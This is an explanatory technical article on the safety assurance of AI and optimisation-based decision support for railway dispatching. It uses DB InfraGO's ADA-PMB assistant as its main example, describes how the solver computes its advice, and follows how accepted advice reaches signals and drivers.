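# Safety assurance of AI decision support for train operations

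## Who controls a train and where software advice enters

Safety assurance of AI decision support for train operations means showing, by argument and evidence, that railway staff can safely rely on software that advises them how to run trains. The software forecasts where trains will get in each other's way and recommends which train should go first, on which track, and sometimes at what speed. Most of its users work in control rooms, but the recommendations they accept soon reach the driver.

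Such advice is still fairly rare. *Self-Organizing Railway Traffic Management* (2026) describes control centres where staff decide from experience and a set of simple rules, with very little software to help them choose. *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (Zieger and Richta, 2025) reports that DB InfraGO, Germany's rail infrastructure manager, is running a recommendation system in six pilot areas, each with 500 to 2,200 train journeys a day.

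### Dispatcher, signaller, driver

In an example from Zieger and Richta, a fast train, number 567, is three minutes late and catching up with a slower train, number 1234, which is on time. Both are approaching a station where points (movable rails that direct a train onto one track or another) let one train wait on a side track while another passes. Somebody has to decide whether 567 overtakes 1234 there or stays behind it.

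The dispatcher makes that decision, and sets the order and routing of trains over a wider area, often a whole corridor. In Germany the dispatcher then telephones the signaller, who sets routes and is responsible for safe train movements in a small, clearly bounded area. The signaller may object, perhaps because they know the station better. Otherwise the signaller requests a route into the side track for train 1234 and, once that train is clear, a route straight through for train 567.

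Neither of them moves anything directly. The request goes to the interlocking, a fail-safe system that clears a signal only after it has set and locked the route and found no conflicting route. The driver of train 567 sees the clear signal, or on some lines a permission on the cab display, and drives on. If the train exceeds its permitted speed or distance, train protection applies the brakes. The European standard for that equipment is the European Train Control System (ETCS).

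Countries divide this work differently, and the job titles can mislead. For *Differences and similarities in European railway disruption management practices*, Schipper and Gerrits observed control rooms in five countries in 2015 and 2016. Germany had dispatchers in seven regional centres, about ten in each, and more than 12,000 signallers, most of them out in signal boxes, some still pulling mechanical levers. The Netherlands had replaced its signal boxes with 13 regional centres. There the *treindienstleider*, who sets routes, could also reschedule trains within a small area, usually around a large station, while a colleague managed traffic across the region. This makes the *treindienstleider* a signaller with some of a dispatcher's powers, but the English titles vary. Schipper and Gerrits use "train dispatcher", while Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues (2026), in *ATO Human Factors Impact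 Assessment Analysis Report*, use "traffic controller" and assign rerouting, replanning and cancellations to a "network controller".

British signallers have some of those powers too. When trains run late, the signaller works out the order in which they should go, which *Signalman (rail)* calls "regulating". Controllers, a separate group, replan the service during larger disruptions. In *How do principles for human-centred automation apply to Disruption Management Decision Support?*, Golightly and Dadashi expect signallers to take over part of the controllers' work as traffic management software improves. In North America, the two jobs are largely combined. The dispatcher (in Canada, the rail traffic controller) authorises train movements over a territory and, according to Surf Wiki's *Train dispatcher*, is also responsible for moving trains and crews economically.

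The division determines how many people review a software recommendation before it is carried out. DB InfraGO plans to replace the telephone call with two on-screen acceptances. The dispatcher accepts a recommendation first, and it then appears to the signaller, who can still reject it. A North American dispatcher would judge the same advice and act on it alone. The signaller's acceptance adds a second check only if the signaller assesses the situation afresh.

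### The layers of train control

Between the decision and the moving train lie several layers of equipment, and only some of them are fail-safe. A fail-safe device is one whose faults leave the railway in a restrictive state: the signal stays red, the train brakes, the track section shows as occupied. From the track upward, the layers are these:

| Layer | What it does | Fail-safe? |
|---|---|---|
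| Track equipment | Moves points, shows signals, closes level crossings, detects trains | Yes |
| Interlocking | Locks routes and keeps conflicting ones apart | Yes |
| Train protection | Brakes a train that exceeds its permitted speed or distance | Yes |
| Route setting | Requests routes from the interlocking, by hand or automatically | No |
| Traffic management system (TMS) | Forecasts train movements, finds conflicts, changes the running plan | No |
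| Dashboard | Shows staff the traffic, the forecasts and any recommendations | No |

So the important boundary runs between route setting and the protective equipment below it. Europe's Rail, the EU's railway research partnership, is drawing that boundary more sharply in a design for future trackside signalling. Chadwick, Golebniak and colleagues (2025), in *Traffic CS System Concept*, put the safety-critical functions into a single trackside protection system and leave the carrying out of the plan to a separate system. In outline it works like this:

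1. The TMS issues a plan for each train, with its path and timings.
2. The plan execution system checks that the plan is feasible and turns it into a timed series of requests, either to move points or to reserve a stretch of track for a particular train.
3. The protection system tests each request against the current state of the railway. It will not move points that lie under a train or within track already reserved. It will not reserve track while a conflicting reservation exists or while any points on or beside the path lie the wrong way.
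4. If a request fails the test, no command goes out.

The plan execution system is supposed to run similar tests first so that refusals are rare, but the protection system's decision is final.

ETCS lines now in service typically have two safety-critical systems, the interlocking and a radio block centre (Golebniak, Kemkemer and colleagues, 2025, *Traffic CS Major Design Decisions*). The radio block centre is a computer that sends each train its movement authority, which is permission to run to a specific location. The interlocking sets a route without reference to the train that will use it, so the radio block centre has to work out which route belongs to which train. An interlocking of this kind can establish that a route is safe to use, but it does not check whether the dispatcher meant the route for train 567 or train 1234.

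### Safety integrity levels and basic integrity

Engineers assign a function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4 according to how dependably it must perform. For functions in continuous use, each level corresponds to a range of tolerable rates of dangerous failure. The range for SIL 4 is 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one dangerous failure in 11,000 to 110,000 years of continuous running. The upper limit for SIL 1 is 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about one in eleven years.

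Basic integrity comes below that. In their glossary, Chadwick and colleagues apply the term both to safety-related functions with a tolerable failure rate above 10⁻⁵ per hour and to functions with no bearing on safety. A supplier's "basic integrity" label on a dashboard could therefore mean that the analysts found no hazard in it, or that they found one and judged that something else would protect against it. In the European design, the protection system is SIL 4 and plan execution is basic integrity.

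Railway-News' *What is Safety Integrity Level (SIL)?* lists on-train CCTV as an example of SIL 1, automatic train operation as SIL 2, low-speed depot signalling as SIL 3 and main-line signalling as SIL 4. Golebniak and colleagues, however, describe the trackside part of automatic train operation as a set of non-safety functions. Both descriptions can be correct, because a function's level depends on what else guards against the same hazard. Europe's Rail's *D8.3 Safety analysis for ATO functions* (2026) finds that failures of the automatic functions could lead to accidents with multiple deaths. But it counts train protection as an independent barrier that fully covers overspeeding, and it takes such barriers into account when setting the SIL of the automatic functions.

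The same reasoning would let a recommendation system stay at basic integrity, provided the barriers beneath it cover its errors. One of those barriers is usually a person. The railway standard *EN 50126-2:2017* (iTeh Standards, 2017) does not allow a SIL to be assigned to a non-electronic function, so a dispatcher's judgement cannot have one. An argument that the software needs no SIL because a person checks its output therefore relies on a barrier whose integrity the standard does not grade.

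Even a high SIL would not by itself make the software safe. iESM guidance on railway engineering safety management warns that integrity against design faults is not enough, because safety also depends on having defined the right safety requirements. If those requirements are wrong, the software can dependably compute the wrong thing.

### Display, forecast, recommendation and automatic action

"AI in the control room" can refer to at least four functions, which fail in different ways and require different things of staff.

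A display gathers information. Danish dispatchers, for instance, enter a reason for every delay of more than three minutes, and colleagues in the national control centre click on a train to read it. An error gives people false information, but they still do all the reasoning themselves.

A forecast extends that picture into the future, for example by marking two trains that will need the same track in ten minutes. Before DB InfraGO introduced its assistant, its software already detected conflicts automatically, but staff relied on experience to decide what to do about them. The danger specific to a forecast is a missed conflict, because staff may stop looking for conflicts that the screen does not show.

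A recommendation is a proposed action that has no effect until a person accepts it. DB InfraGO's assistant lists the trains involved, the place and the time left to act. It is AI only in a loose sense, because its recommendations come from mathematical optimisation and machine learning only helps the optimiser to finish sooner. Zieger and Richta considered machine learning unsuitable for the main task because its results are hard to explain, and an infrastructure manager must not discriminate between train companies.

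With an automatic action, the software carries out its choice unless somebody intervenes. Golightly and Dadashi describe automatic route setting as routine, whereas decision support for managing disruption is far less common. Experience with route setting has been mixed. Some signallers switched it off altogether where they could not tell what it was about to do or had too little time to intervene.

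One product may contain all four functions. Austria's ARAMIS system, as Schipper and Gerrits describe it, tracks trains, predicts conflicts, generates solutions and sets routes automatically. An assessor who knows only that a control room uses ARAMIS therefore knows very little about what the staff there still decide, and has to assess each function separately.

### Grades of automation

Railways also have a scale for automation on the train, the grade of automation (GoA). At GoA1 the driver controls traction and brakes by hand, under the supervision of train protection. At GoA2, automatic train operation (ATO) accelerates the train, brakes it and stops it at stations while a driver remains in the cab. At GoA3 there is no driver in the cab, but staff remain on board. At GoA4 the train runs unattended.

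A train still has a driver at GoA2, but the job changes considerably from GoA1. Dressler and colleagues describe a shift from driving to supervising, with long quiet periods and occasional urgent decisions. For example, if the driver doesn't take over when the train enters a zone where ATO may not operate, the emergency brake comes on.

The GoA scale covers only driving, but the amount of automation behind a train's movement also depends on the control room. A GoA1 train may well run on routes that software chose and set, with no human decision until the driver reads the signal. On a GoA2 train, the on-board equipment receives a change of plan from the control room as new timings and adjusts the train's speed without any decision by the driver.

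### Why advice above the interlocking needs a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Safety cases are expensive to produce, and a reasonable objection to requiring one for advisory software is that bad advice can cause delays but not deaths if the interlocking and train protection block every dangerous movement. The European design relies on similar reasoning. Golebniak and colleagues want safety approval of the protection system to proceed independently of operational planning, because the protection logic needs only reliable data about the track and the trains.

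The objection is largely right for ordinary running on a fully equipped line. But the protective layers check only for hazards their designers gave them rules and data for, and a recommendation could create others. In degraded operation, some of the signalling is also unavailable, so trains run on spoken or written authority and the signaller has to make some of the checks the interlocking would normally make. Delays and conflicts tend to arise in these periods, and that is when advice is most useful to a dispatcher. DB InfraGO intends its assistant particularly for stressful situations with many conflicts at once.

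The remaining safeguard is then the person who accepts or rejects the recommendation. That person is susceptible to automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated advice instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. A safety case for the advice therefore has to show which wrong recommendations the equipment below will stop, and why a dispatcher, signaller or driver can be expected to notice the others in time.

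## How a control-room dashboard computes a recommendation

DB InfraGO's assistant is called ADA-PMB, a German abbreviation for automatic dispatching assistance based on a model of railway operations. About once a minute, it takes data from the control centre, turns them into a mathematical problem, solves it and translates the answer into a short message for the dispatcher. An error in an early step usually carries through to the message, because the later steps have little other information.

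### Data and the snapshot

The control centre supplies a list of closed or restricted tracks and a detailed track model that includes the position of each signal and stopping place. It also supplies the timetable, data about each train, the latest position reports and the routes the interlocking has already set.

ADA-PMB needs more accurate track data than a dispatcher does, because a dispatcher who knows the area can work around a mistake in the track plan and the software can't. Richta, Rittner and Große therefore expected to check the track model, and probably correct it in places, before opening each new pilot area (*Automatische Dispositionsunterstützung mit ADA-PMB*, 2022).

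Train data can be badly wrong too. At a meeting with its customers, DB InfraGO (2026) reported a rise in faulty entries, such as an 850-tonne train listed as 10 metres long. According to Richta (2025), who heads DB InfraGO's work on algorithms for operations, ADA-PMB checks its inputs for plausibility, and that entry should fail the check. But an entry that understates a train's length by 80 metres might well pass, and the software could then recommend a side track too short for the train.

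The program next takes a snapshot of all this and limits it to one area and period. Zieger and Richta consider the next 20 minutes enough in many cases, since too much changes over a longer period. The Munich suburban pilot looks 30 minutes ahead, and single-track lines with widely spaced passing places may need an even longer window. The solver then works on the railway as it was at the time of the snapshot.

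### Routes, speeds and total delay

For each train, the program works out the possible routes and marks those that exclude one another. It also needs speed profiles, which give the train's speed at each point along a route. In the model, a train must be able to stop at any main signal and accelerate again to full speed. In Zieger and Richta's example, these requirements alone produce ten profiles for a single section between two main signals. Two trains on that section would have 200 combinations of profile and order, and ten trains would have about 3.6 × 10¹⁶, not counting the choice of track.

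The search for the best combination is a mixed-integer optimisation, a type of problem in which some of the unknowns are yes-or-no choices. The solver chooses each train's path and speed profile, and the order of trains on each section. Its objective is the smallest total delay at passenger stops, with allowance for train priorities. In simplified form:

minimise Σ wᵢ · dᵢₛ

Here dᵢₛ is the delay of train i at stop s, and wᵢ is a weight for that train's priority. To keep the solution physically and operationally possible, the constraints require that trains make their booked stops, that no train takes less than its minimum running time, that a train that enters a section also leaves it, and that trains on the same section keep their order.

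The objective measures only delay. Two plans that produce the same delay score the same, even if one takes a train through a section where the signaller has to authorise movements by voice. The scores differ only if somebody has entered that section as restricted.

### Two trains at one station

Trains 1234 and 567 show how the objective works. All the times that follow are illustrative.

Train 567 is scheduled to overtake train 1234 at station X. Train 1234 waits in the side track while 567 runs through at 10:00, then leaves at 10:02. Trains on the line must stay two minutes apart. Train 567 takes 9 minutes from X to the next stop, Y, and train 1234 takes 16, so on a normal day they reach Y at 10:09 and 10:18. Today 567 is three minutes late and cannot pass X before 10:03.

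| | 1234 reaches Y | 567 reaches Y | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overtaking: 1234 leaves at 10:02 | 10:18, on time | 10:20, 11 minutes late | 11 minutes |
| Overtaking: 1234 leaves at 10:05 | 10:21, 3 minutes late | 10:12, 3 minutes late | 6 minutes |

Overtaking saves five minutes, so the software would recommend it. Weighting the trains by priority would reverse the recommendation only if a minute of delay to train 567 counted less than three-eighths as much as a minute of delay to train 1234.

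The answer is more sensitive to how late 567 is. If it is d minutes late, overtaking makes both trains d minutes late at Y, for a total delay of 2d. Keeping 567 behind gives a total delay of 11 minutes for any value of d up to 11. The break-even point is therefore 5.5 minutes, and 1234 should go first if 567 is later than that.

### Sixty seconds and ten per cent

A dispatcher could do that sum on paper, but for a whole area ADA-PMB uses a commercial solver from Gurobi, which works by branch and bound. The solver splits the problem into branches, such as one in which train 567 goes first and another in which train 1234 does. For each branch it calculates a bound, a total delay that no plan in the branch can go below. If the bound is higher than the total delay of the best complete plan found so far, the solver can discard the branch without looking at the plans in it.

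The same bounds show how much the best plan so far could still be improved. If that plan has a total delay of 100 minutes and no remaining branch can do better than 92, the gap is 8%, and any better plan would save at most eight minutes. ADA-PMB stops the search after 60 seconds and uses the plan only if the gap is no more than 10%. Richta gives a target of under 30 seconds for suburban networks, where trains run at similar speeds.

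The 10% applies to the area as a whole, not to each conflict in it. Suppose the best possible plan for a busy area has a total delay of 200 minutes. An otherwise identical plan that keeps train 567 behind train 1234 has a total delay of 205 minutes, which is 2.5% worse and could easily pass. So the software can meet the quality test and still give the wrong advice about a pair of trains.

Some runs will miss the limit. Zieger and Richta's example of a quality target is that at least 90% of runs at peak times should reach the 10% gap. A run that falls short yields no new advice. Because the problem grows faster than the traffic, failures probably cluster in crowded situations, where DB InfraGO most wants help. The dispatcher therefore needs to know why a window is empty, since it could mean that there is nothing to fix or that the solver ran out of time.

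### From solution to screen

Trains keep moving while the solver works, so the program compares the solution with the current state of the tracks and trains before displaying anything. It then tries to reproduce the solution's planned speeds and times as closely as the newer information allows.

This step catches some outdated advice but does not search for a new best plan. Suppose train 567 loses another four minutes after the snapshot. The program may well keep recommending the overtaking because it is still possible. But with 567 now seven minutes late, overtaking would result in 14 minutes of total delay, compared with 11 if 1234 goes first. The next run should correct this a minute or so later, if nobody has acted on the advice by then.

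A recommendation can concern the order of trains, the track or line they use, or, on single-track lines, where two trains pass. In the Berlin pilot, the most urgent recommendation appeared at the top of the list.

The current message does not show the 6 and the 11 from the example, so a dispatcher who doubts the advice can't tell whether the alternative was nearly as good or much worse. DB InfraGO plans to display the effects of a change once it has built the advice into the main control screen.

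### Why machine learning only supplies hints

Before the solver starts, ADA-PMB gives it hints, which are suggested values for some of the unknowns, to steer the search towards a promising region. ADA-PMB takes these from its previous solution where it can, since traffic rarely changes completely between two runs. For the remaining trains, a machine-learning model predicts the speed profile. DB trained the model on earlier traffic situations and the solutions the optimiser had found for them.

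Richta estimates the performance gain at up to about 10%. The team also tested learned hints about which train should go first, but these brought no significant improvement and are not in use.

The solver can depart from any hint, so a bad hint cannot make an impossible plan look valid. But a bad hint can waste time, and the solver could reach its 60-second limit without producing any advice.

Richta and colleagues argue that because DB must not discriminate between train companies, every dispatching decision must be objectively traceable, which they think rules out most machine learning. Zieger and Richta add that a learned model may find a good solution that no one can prove is the best. They also report that pure machine learning usually struggles where suburban, long-distance and freight trains share tracks.

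An earlier DB system shows why the company did not write rules instead. It resolved conflicts two trains at a time, using rules that operations experts had helped to write. Control centres tested it for a year in 2011 and 2012, and it gave useful support but never went into regular use for dispatching. With this approach, solving one conflict can create the next, and nobody can easily measure how far the result is from the best solution.

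Anyone with access to the optimisation model can inspect its priority weights, and the optimality gap proves how close a solution is to the best one, which a neural network does not do. But this proof does little to explain to a dispatcher why train 567 should go first, because the reason may be the combined effect on a dozen other trains. An optimiser with unfair weights would also still discriminate, even though the bias could be traced. In Germany the federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, checks the tool for bias towards DB's own trains.

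### What the model leaves out

ADA-PMB does not consider roster conflicts, in which two journeys need the same staff or vehicle. Zieger and Richta attribute such omissions partly to missing data. Richta and Deutsch (2024) show in *KI in der Disposition für eine modernere Bahn* that the train companies plan and dispatch crews and vehicles themselves.

This can make the software recommend the wrong option. Suppose the driver and the conductor of 1234 each have to join a different train at Y with no time to spare, while nobody on 567 does. Overtaking then makes two more trains three minutes late each. The true total delay is 12 minutes, one more than if 567 had stayed behind, but the software would still calculate 6. Some suppliers are working on adding the missing information. Europe's Rail's *Real Time Intelligence* (2026), a collection of posters from 26 demonstrations, describes a system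 by the Siemens company Hacon that imports the dependencies between trains and their crews and vehicles.

Area boundaries are another weak point. DB cannot optimise the whole network within a minute, so it divides the network into areas and optimises each separately. Zieger and Richta describe two trains that swap places in area A before entering area B. If B's calculation still uses the old order, it produces a long, unnecessary wait for a third train coming the other way.

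To remedy this, A sends its result to B, which uses it in its next run. Information about a train passes only in the direction the train is travelling, so a problem in B does not change the plan in A. The calculations also finish at different times, and it may take several runs before the plans for neighbouring areas are consistent. Until then, two dispatchers may be reading conflicting advice.

An optimiser needs no past examples to handle a rare disruption such as a blocked tunnel, because it can calculate a way round the blockage from the track model. But it depends on somebody entering the blockage correctly and promptly. Railway Gazette International's *DB InfraGO embraces artifical intelligence to support train dispatchers* (2025) reports that regional control centres can supply such updates as they arise, and that accurate data on closures are critical. Richta describes the tool as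 supporting regular dispatching, not the management of major disruption, which is a narrower role than its publicity might suggest.

### Learned methods and language models

Other developers rely more on learned models. The methods differ in what they optimise and in what a developer can prove about their output.

| Method | What it optimises | What a developer can prove | How it typically fails |
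|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical optimisation | Total weighted delay in a model of the railway | The plan obeys the modelled constraints and lies within a stated distance of the best one | Wrong or outdated data, missing constraints, no answer in time |
| Supervised learning | Agreement with recorded examples | Nothing about a single new case, only error rates on past ones | Drift, rare events, habits copied from the records |
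| Reinforcement learning | A reward earned in a simulator | Usually nothing general, though a simulator can test each plan | Differences between the simulator and the railway, a badly chosen reward |
| Language model | Likely text, adjusted by further training and instructions | Nothing by itself, though separate software can check each plan | Plausible plans that break a rule, explanations that do not match the real reason |

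Supervised learning is best suited to forecasts. Deutsche Bahn's *Reisendeninformation* (2026) describes a system that combines AI methods with expert knowledge to forecast delays for passengers, updated every minute. Such forecasts still leave a lot of room for error. Deutsche Bahn's target was a forecast quality above 74% for late trains by December 2026, according to Bundesregierung (2026), an answer from the German government to parliament.

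The Swedish research institute RISE feeds running times predicted by a learned model into an optimiser. Any proof that a plan is good then holds only if the forecasts are right. If a new timetable or type of train makes the training data unrepresentative, which engineers call drift, the optimiser will keep producing plans based on slightly wrong running times. Drift is less of a problem for ADA-PMB because errors in its learned hints affect only the speed of the search.

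Developers can attach explanations to a learned model. *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms* (Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta, 2025) mentions a railway system by Sobrie and Verschelde that uses SHAP, a technique for estimating how much each input contributed to a prediction. This can help staff notice that a forecast rests on an odd input, but it does not prove that the forecast is right.

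In reinforcement learning, software tries out actions in a simulator and learns which earn the most reward. Deutsche Bahn uses it in KI Dispo, a tool for train companies' dispatchers. The tool can show the effect of an action up to an hour ahead. KI Dispo's goal is punctuality for passengers, whereas ADA-PMB minimises delay across all the trains in an area. The two programs could therefore give two dispatchers conflicting advice about the same late train, even when both are working correctly.

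Applying the method to a whole network is still mostly a research topic. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which many learning agents reroute trains in simulators such as Flatland, while established traffic management systems rely heavily on conventional optimisation. A simulator may leave out a driver who is slow to start or a door that sticks, and advice that depends on tight timing will then look better in training than on the railway.

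The Spanish supplier Enyse showed a system at the Europe's Rail event in Sweden in May 2026 that uses two language models to resolve conflicts. One proposes a solution and the other, called the critic, challenges it. A network controller must then approve the result. The critic may miss the same errors as the model it checks, so its agreement is much weaker evidence than a mathematical bound. Conventional software that tests each solution against the track layout and the operating rules would be a stronger safeguard.

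A language model's other role is to act as an interface. Europe's Rail's *Artificial Intelligence and Automation Take Centre Stage at the Real-Time Intelligence Event* (2026) describes conversational tools intended to make traffic management software easier to use. A language model can turn an optimiser's output into fluent sentences, but those sentences may include a reason that played no part in the calculation. Staff who judge the advice by its explanation would then not be assessing how the optimiser produced it.

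### In use and on trial by late 2026

ADA-PMB started on the Berlin suburban network in 2020 and moved to mixed traffic, between Frankfurt and Hanau, in November 2022. Zieger and Richta's list of six areas dates from early 2025, and the areas have changed since. By September 2025 Richta had marked the Berlin pilot as finished, and two others had begun that spring, between Munich and Lindau and on the line from Hanau to Flieden. In November Railway Gazette International reported four active regions: Frankfurt, Munich–Lindau, Stuttgart–Plochingen and North Rhine-Westphalia.

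DB InfraGO then planned to show the advice on its main dispatching screens by December 2026 and to have the full digital workflow by the end of 2027. Trackopedia's *DB InfraGO deploys AI-based scheduling assistant ADA-PMB* gives only the 2027 date.

Most German dispatchers still work without such help. mofair, an association of passenger railways that compete with Deutsche Bahn, complains in *Offensive für Zuverlässigkeit und Wachstum* (2025) that dispatchers work largely without intelligent IT systems. In 2024, Deutsche Bahn employees Richta and Deutsch also named the lack of system support for detecting and resolving conflicts as a main challenge.

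The Swiss national railway, SBB, uses its Rail Control System for real-time monitoring and dynamic routing options, according to Leyli-abadi and colleagues. Elsewhere, "AI" may refer to something different. *Railways deploy AI-enabled War Room to manage festive rush at 38 stations* (Thakur, 2026) describes an Indian Railways centre used mainly to monitor crowds. The centre also tracks trains and delays and helps officials analyse what caused the delays, so it is a display with some analysis rather than a source of recommendations about which train goes first.

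The May 2026 demonstrations covered a wide range of methods. The results below are the developers' own:

| Developer | Method | Setting | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ÖBB, Austria, with a software research centre | Path search and heuristics | Simulation | Conflicts among up to 79 trains solved in under 10 seconds, against a limit of 120 |
| Hacon | Exact optimisation | Railway between Narvik and Bjørnfjell, Norway | Conflict-free plan for the next two hours within 20 seconds |
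| SNCF and Université Gustave Eiffel, France | Optimisation with local rerouting | Simulation, including Paris Saint-Lazare | Delay 50 to 60% lower than under the original plan |
| Indra, Spain | Automatic conflict resolution | Laboratory, with Estonian network data | Conflicts resolved until traffic is stable |
| Mermec, Italy | Graph-based optimisation | Evaluation by the Italian infrastructure manager | Operating constraints consistently respected |
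| Enyse | Two language models | Simulation and testing, with Spanish network data | Proposals in under a minute; depots and terminal stations still under test |
| RISE | Learned running times and optimisation | Live trains on a single-track line in Sweden | High precision, solution quality and speed |

Several of these figures measure only computing speed. A plan that arrives in ten seconds may still be based on a wrong train length or a missing closure. The French figure measures delay, and the benefit remained considerable when the developers used imprecise data. But they compared the optimiser with trains running to the original plan, which a competent dispatcher would also have changed, so the 50 to 60% does not measure how much better the software is than the people it would advise.

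The demonstrations also differ in what they leave to the dispatcher. Indra's system returns control to the dispatcher once traffic is stable, because the dispatcher's experience offers a wider range of solutions. ÖBB's prototype starts a countdown when it detects a conflict and applies its own solution at the end unless the dispatcher steps in. A dispatcher who is busy elsewhere therefore accepts the solution by default.

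Figures on delay from live operation are scarcer. The most detailed come from DB's own study of advice on the order in which trains should join a line in the Frankfurt area. Trains ran in the recommended order 7,183 times (about 70%) and in a different order 3,048 times. When the order matched, trains gained about 100 seconds on average relative to their schedule. The effect varied widely by location and was weak at Frankfurt's main station.

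Neither number measures how much the advice contributed. Dispatchers may have chosen the recommended order without looking at the recommendation, so 70% is not an acceptance rate. They may also have departed from the advice mostly when things were already going badly, in which case part of the 100 seconds would be due to the situation rather than their decision. DB could separate these effects by showing the recommendations only on randomly chosen days.

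## How accepted advice reaches signals, trains and drivers

If the dispatcher agrees that train 567 should overtake train 1234 at station X, that alone changes nothing on the track. Train 1234 still has to stay in the side track until 10:05, and train 567 needs a clear route through the station at 10:03. The decision can reach the signals by telephone or through software that sets routes from the running plan. It can also go to the trains, as speed advice for a driver or as timings for automatic equipment.

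### A second window and a telephone call

In the German pilots, ADA-PMB displays its advice in a separate window next to the main control screen. When a message suggests an overtaking, the dispatcher looks for the station and the two train numbers on the main screen. If the overtaking makes sense, the dispatcher telephones the signaller. A sample message in Richta's slides, *Automatische Dispositions-Assistenz auf Basis des Produktionsmodells Betrieb (ADA-PMB)* (2025), also gives the time left for that call.

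The dispatcher can stop the overtaking by not ringing the signaller, and the signaller can stop it by objecting. If the window freezes, dispatching continues as it did before the pilot. If train 567 loses more time while they are talking, they can change their minds in the same call.

The drawback is that all this takes time, and Zieger and Richta report that recommendations go unused as a result, especially in very stressful situations with many conflicts. They don't say how many. If reading, searching and telephoning took two minutes per recommendation, a dispatcher who did nothing else could deal with ten in the 20 minutes that the program typically looks ahead, and several of those would probably be out of date before the dispatcher reached them. At busy times, relying on the telephone therefore prevents good advice from being carried out as well as bad.

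### Two acceptances on screen

In DB InfraGO's planned replacement, the dispatcher and then the signaller accept a proposal on screen. A warning symbol appears at station X on the main screen, and the dispatcher clicks on it to see the proposed overtaking. The dispatcher and signaller need to talk only if the signaller rejects what the dispatcher has accepted. In Richta's outline of the process, the signaller still checks safety and carries out the decision, so the advisory software does not set the route itself.

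This plan depended on a new national control system, which was in service by July 2025, according to *DB InfraGo completes IT system migration* (Soland, 2025). The German rail reliability task force, Taskforce Zuverlässige Bahn (2026), expects the link to the assistant by early 2027, slightly later than the December 2026 date DB InfraGO gave last year. The task force also wants Wi-Fi and new client computers installed in outlying signal boxes during 2026, so some boxes evidently can't yet receive recommendations on screen.

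Some lines have no dispatcher to make the first decision. These lines are usually quieter, but only the signaller judges the advice. On parts of the Munich–Lindau line, Richta told Railway Gazette International, the signaller receives the advice, decides, makes the safety check and authorises the movement. Signallers there began using ADA-PMB in 2025, and the task force wants to extend it to other lines without dispatchers.

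Even with two people, the screens allow time to pass between their decisions. Suppose the dispatcher accepts the overtaking when train 567 is three minutes late. The signaller is busy with a faulty level crossing and opens the message four minutes later, when 567 is six minutes late. This is past the break-even point of 5.5 minutes in the earlier example, so the overtaking would now cause 12 minutes of total delay instead of 11. The extra minute hardly matters, but a closure entered during those four minutes would matter a good deal. Zieger and Richta describe a comparison with the latest situation before the dispatcher sees the advice, but they don't describe another before the signaller sees it.

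If the digital link fails, staff can go back to the telephone. DB already works this way, for example, with the orders drivers need to pass a failed signal. According to Deutsche Bahn's *Faktenblatt Digitaler Befehl* (2026), the old procedure remains as a fallback for places without mobile coverage. DB InfraGO's *Digitaler Befehl* (2026) gives a total of about 10 minutes per train for orders issued by hand and 2 to 3 minutes for digital ones, in a case where the signaller filled in a separate form by hand for every speed restriction. An overtaking needs no form, so sending it digitally would save less time.

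In April 2026 about half of these orders were still handwritten, so signallers regularly practised both methods. Once nearly all orders are sent on screen, signallers will rarely use the handwritten fallback, and mostly during disruption.

### Routes set from the plan

With automatic route setting, nobody has to request each route. Britain has used it since the late 1980s, and Balfe (2010), in *Appropriate automation of rail signalling systems*, describes how it works:

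1. Each day the system downloads the timetable, which contains codes for every train's route and timings.
2. It keeps a list of the trains in its area and the routes they need.
3. It compares them to find trains that will use the same track in the same or opposite directions, or lines that cross.
4. If two trains need the same route at once, it calculates a weighted delay from their priority, their current lateness and their predicted progress. It then sets the route for the train whose movement causes the least delay.

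So the British system makes its own dispatching decisions. If a separate program recommends the overtaking and a dispatcher accepts it, somebody has to make sure that route setting follows the same decision. Otherwise the system, using different weights or predictions, might release train 1234 at 10:02. The signaller would have little warning, because the screen shows a route only once the system has set it.

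Simpler systems take the order of trains from the plan. Transport for NSW's *Traffic Management Systems* (2024), a standard for railways in the Australian state of New South Wales, requires routes to follow the trains' running order. Train 1234 therefore waits as long as train 567 is ahead of it in that order, whereas a first-come, first-served system would let 1234 go as soon as it was ready.

The Australian software may request a route only if the train is in the right place, the track is available, no restriction affects the route and the signaller has allowed automatic operation. The signaller can override a request or switch the software off for a selected area at any time. The software must also switch itself off in some cases, such as when it detects protection for a worksite or can no longer rely on its data. But under the standard, route setting is designed on the basis that all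 safety and conflict issues have already been resolved, and it carries out the order of trains without checking whether that order is good.

The request then goes to the interlocking. Under Transport for NSW's *Signalling Interlocking and Traffic Management System Interface* (2024), since superseded, the TMS sends a control, such as a route request, and checks for the matching indication from the interlocking. If the indication doesn't arrive within the allowed time, the TMS detects that the control has failed. It may not identify the cause, so the signaller may have to find out whether a track circuit has failed or the plan was impossible.

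This path usually takes seconds, which is its main advantage, but a sound decision can become a bad one after the software has taken it over. If train 567 breaks down before station X, train 1234 will wait for it on the side track until somebody changes the order.

Staff must also be able to work without the software. Transport for NSW asks for 99.99% availability and a mean time between failures of more than 50,000 hours. A system that failed once every 50,000 hours (nearly six years) could be down for five hours each time and still meet the availability requirement.

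### Speed advice in the cab

A driver advisory system shows the driver a recommended speed. In a connected system (C-DAS), the recommendation is updated when the running plan changes, and the train reports its progress to the control room. For train 567, the system might advise the driver to ease off a few kilometres before station X, to avoid braking for a red signal and accelerating again once train 1234 is out of the way.

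The demonstrations that Europe's Rail collected in May 2026 include one of these systems on a single-track line in southern Sweden. A traffic controller updated the plan, and the software calculated target points from it, each with a position, a time and a speed. The equipment on the train turned these into speed advice. It sent back the train's position and speed and reported whether the train could still reach the target. In a separate simulation by the Spanish research centre CEIT, trains reported their status every 15 seconds.

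In earlier trials, trains without C-DAS did not keep to the plan, so trains with it sometimes had to stop for them unexpectedly. The Swedish system therefore adjusts the plan to suit all trains, including those without C-DAS.

The driver can ignore the advice, and permission to move still comes only from the signals or the cab display. If the radio link fails, the driver can run to the timetable and the signals as before, but outdated advice left on the display could contradict the signals. For example, if the dispatcher cancels the overtaking just after the link to train 567 drops, the cab may still show the speed for a clear run through station X, while the signal ahead is red because train 1234 has left first. Blanking any advice beyond a certain age would avoid this contradiction.

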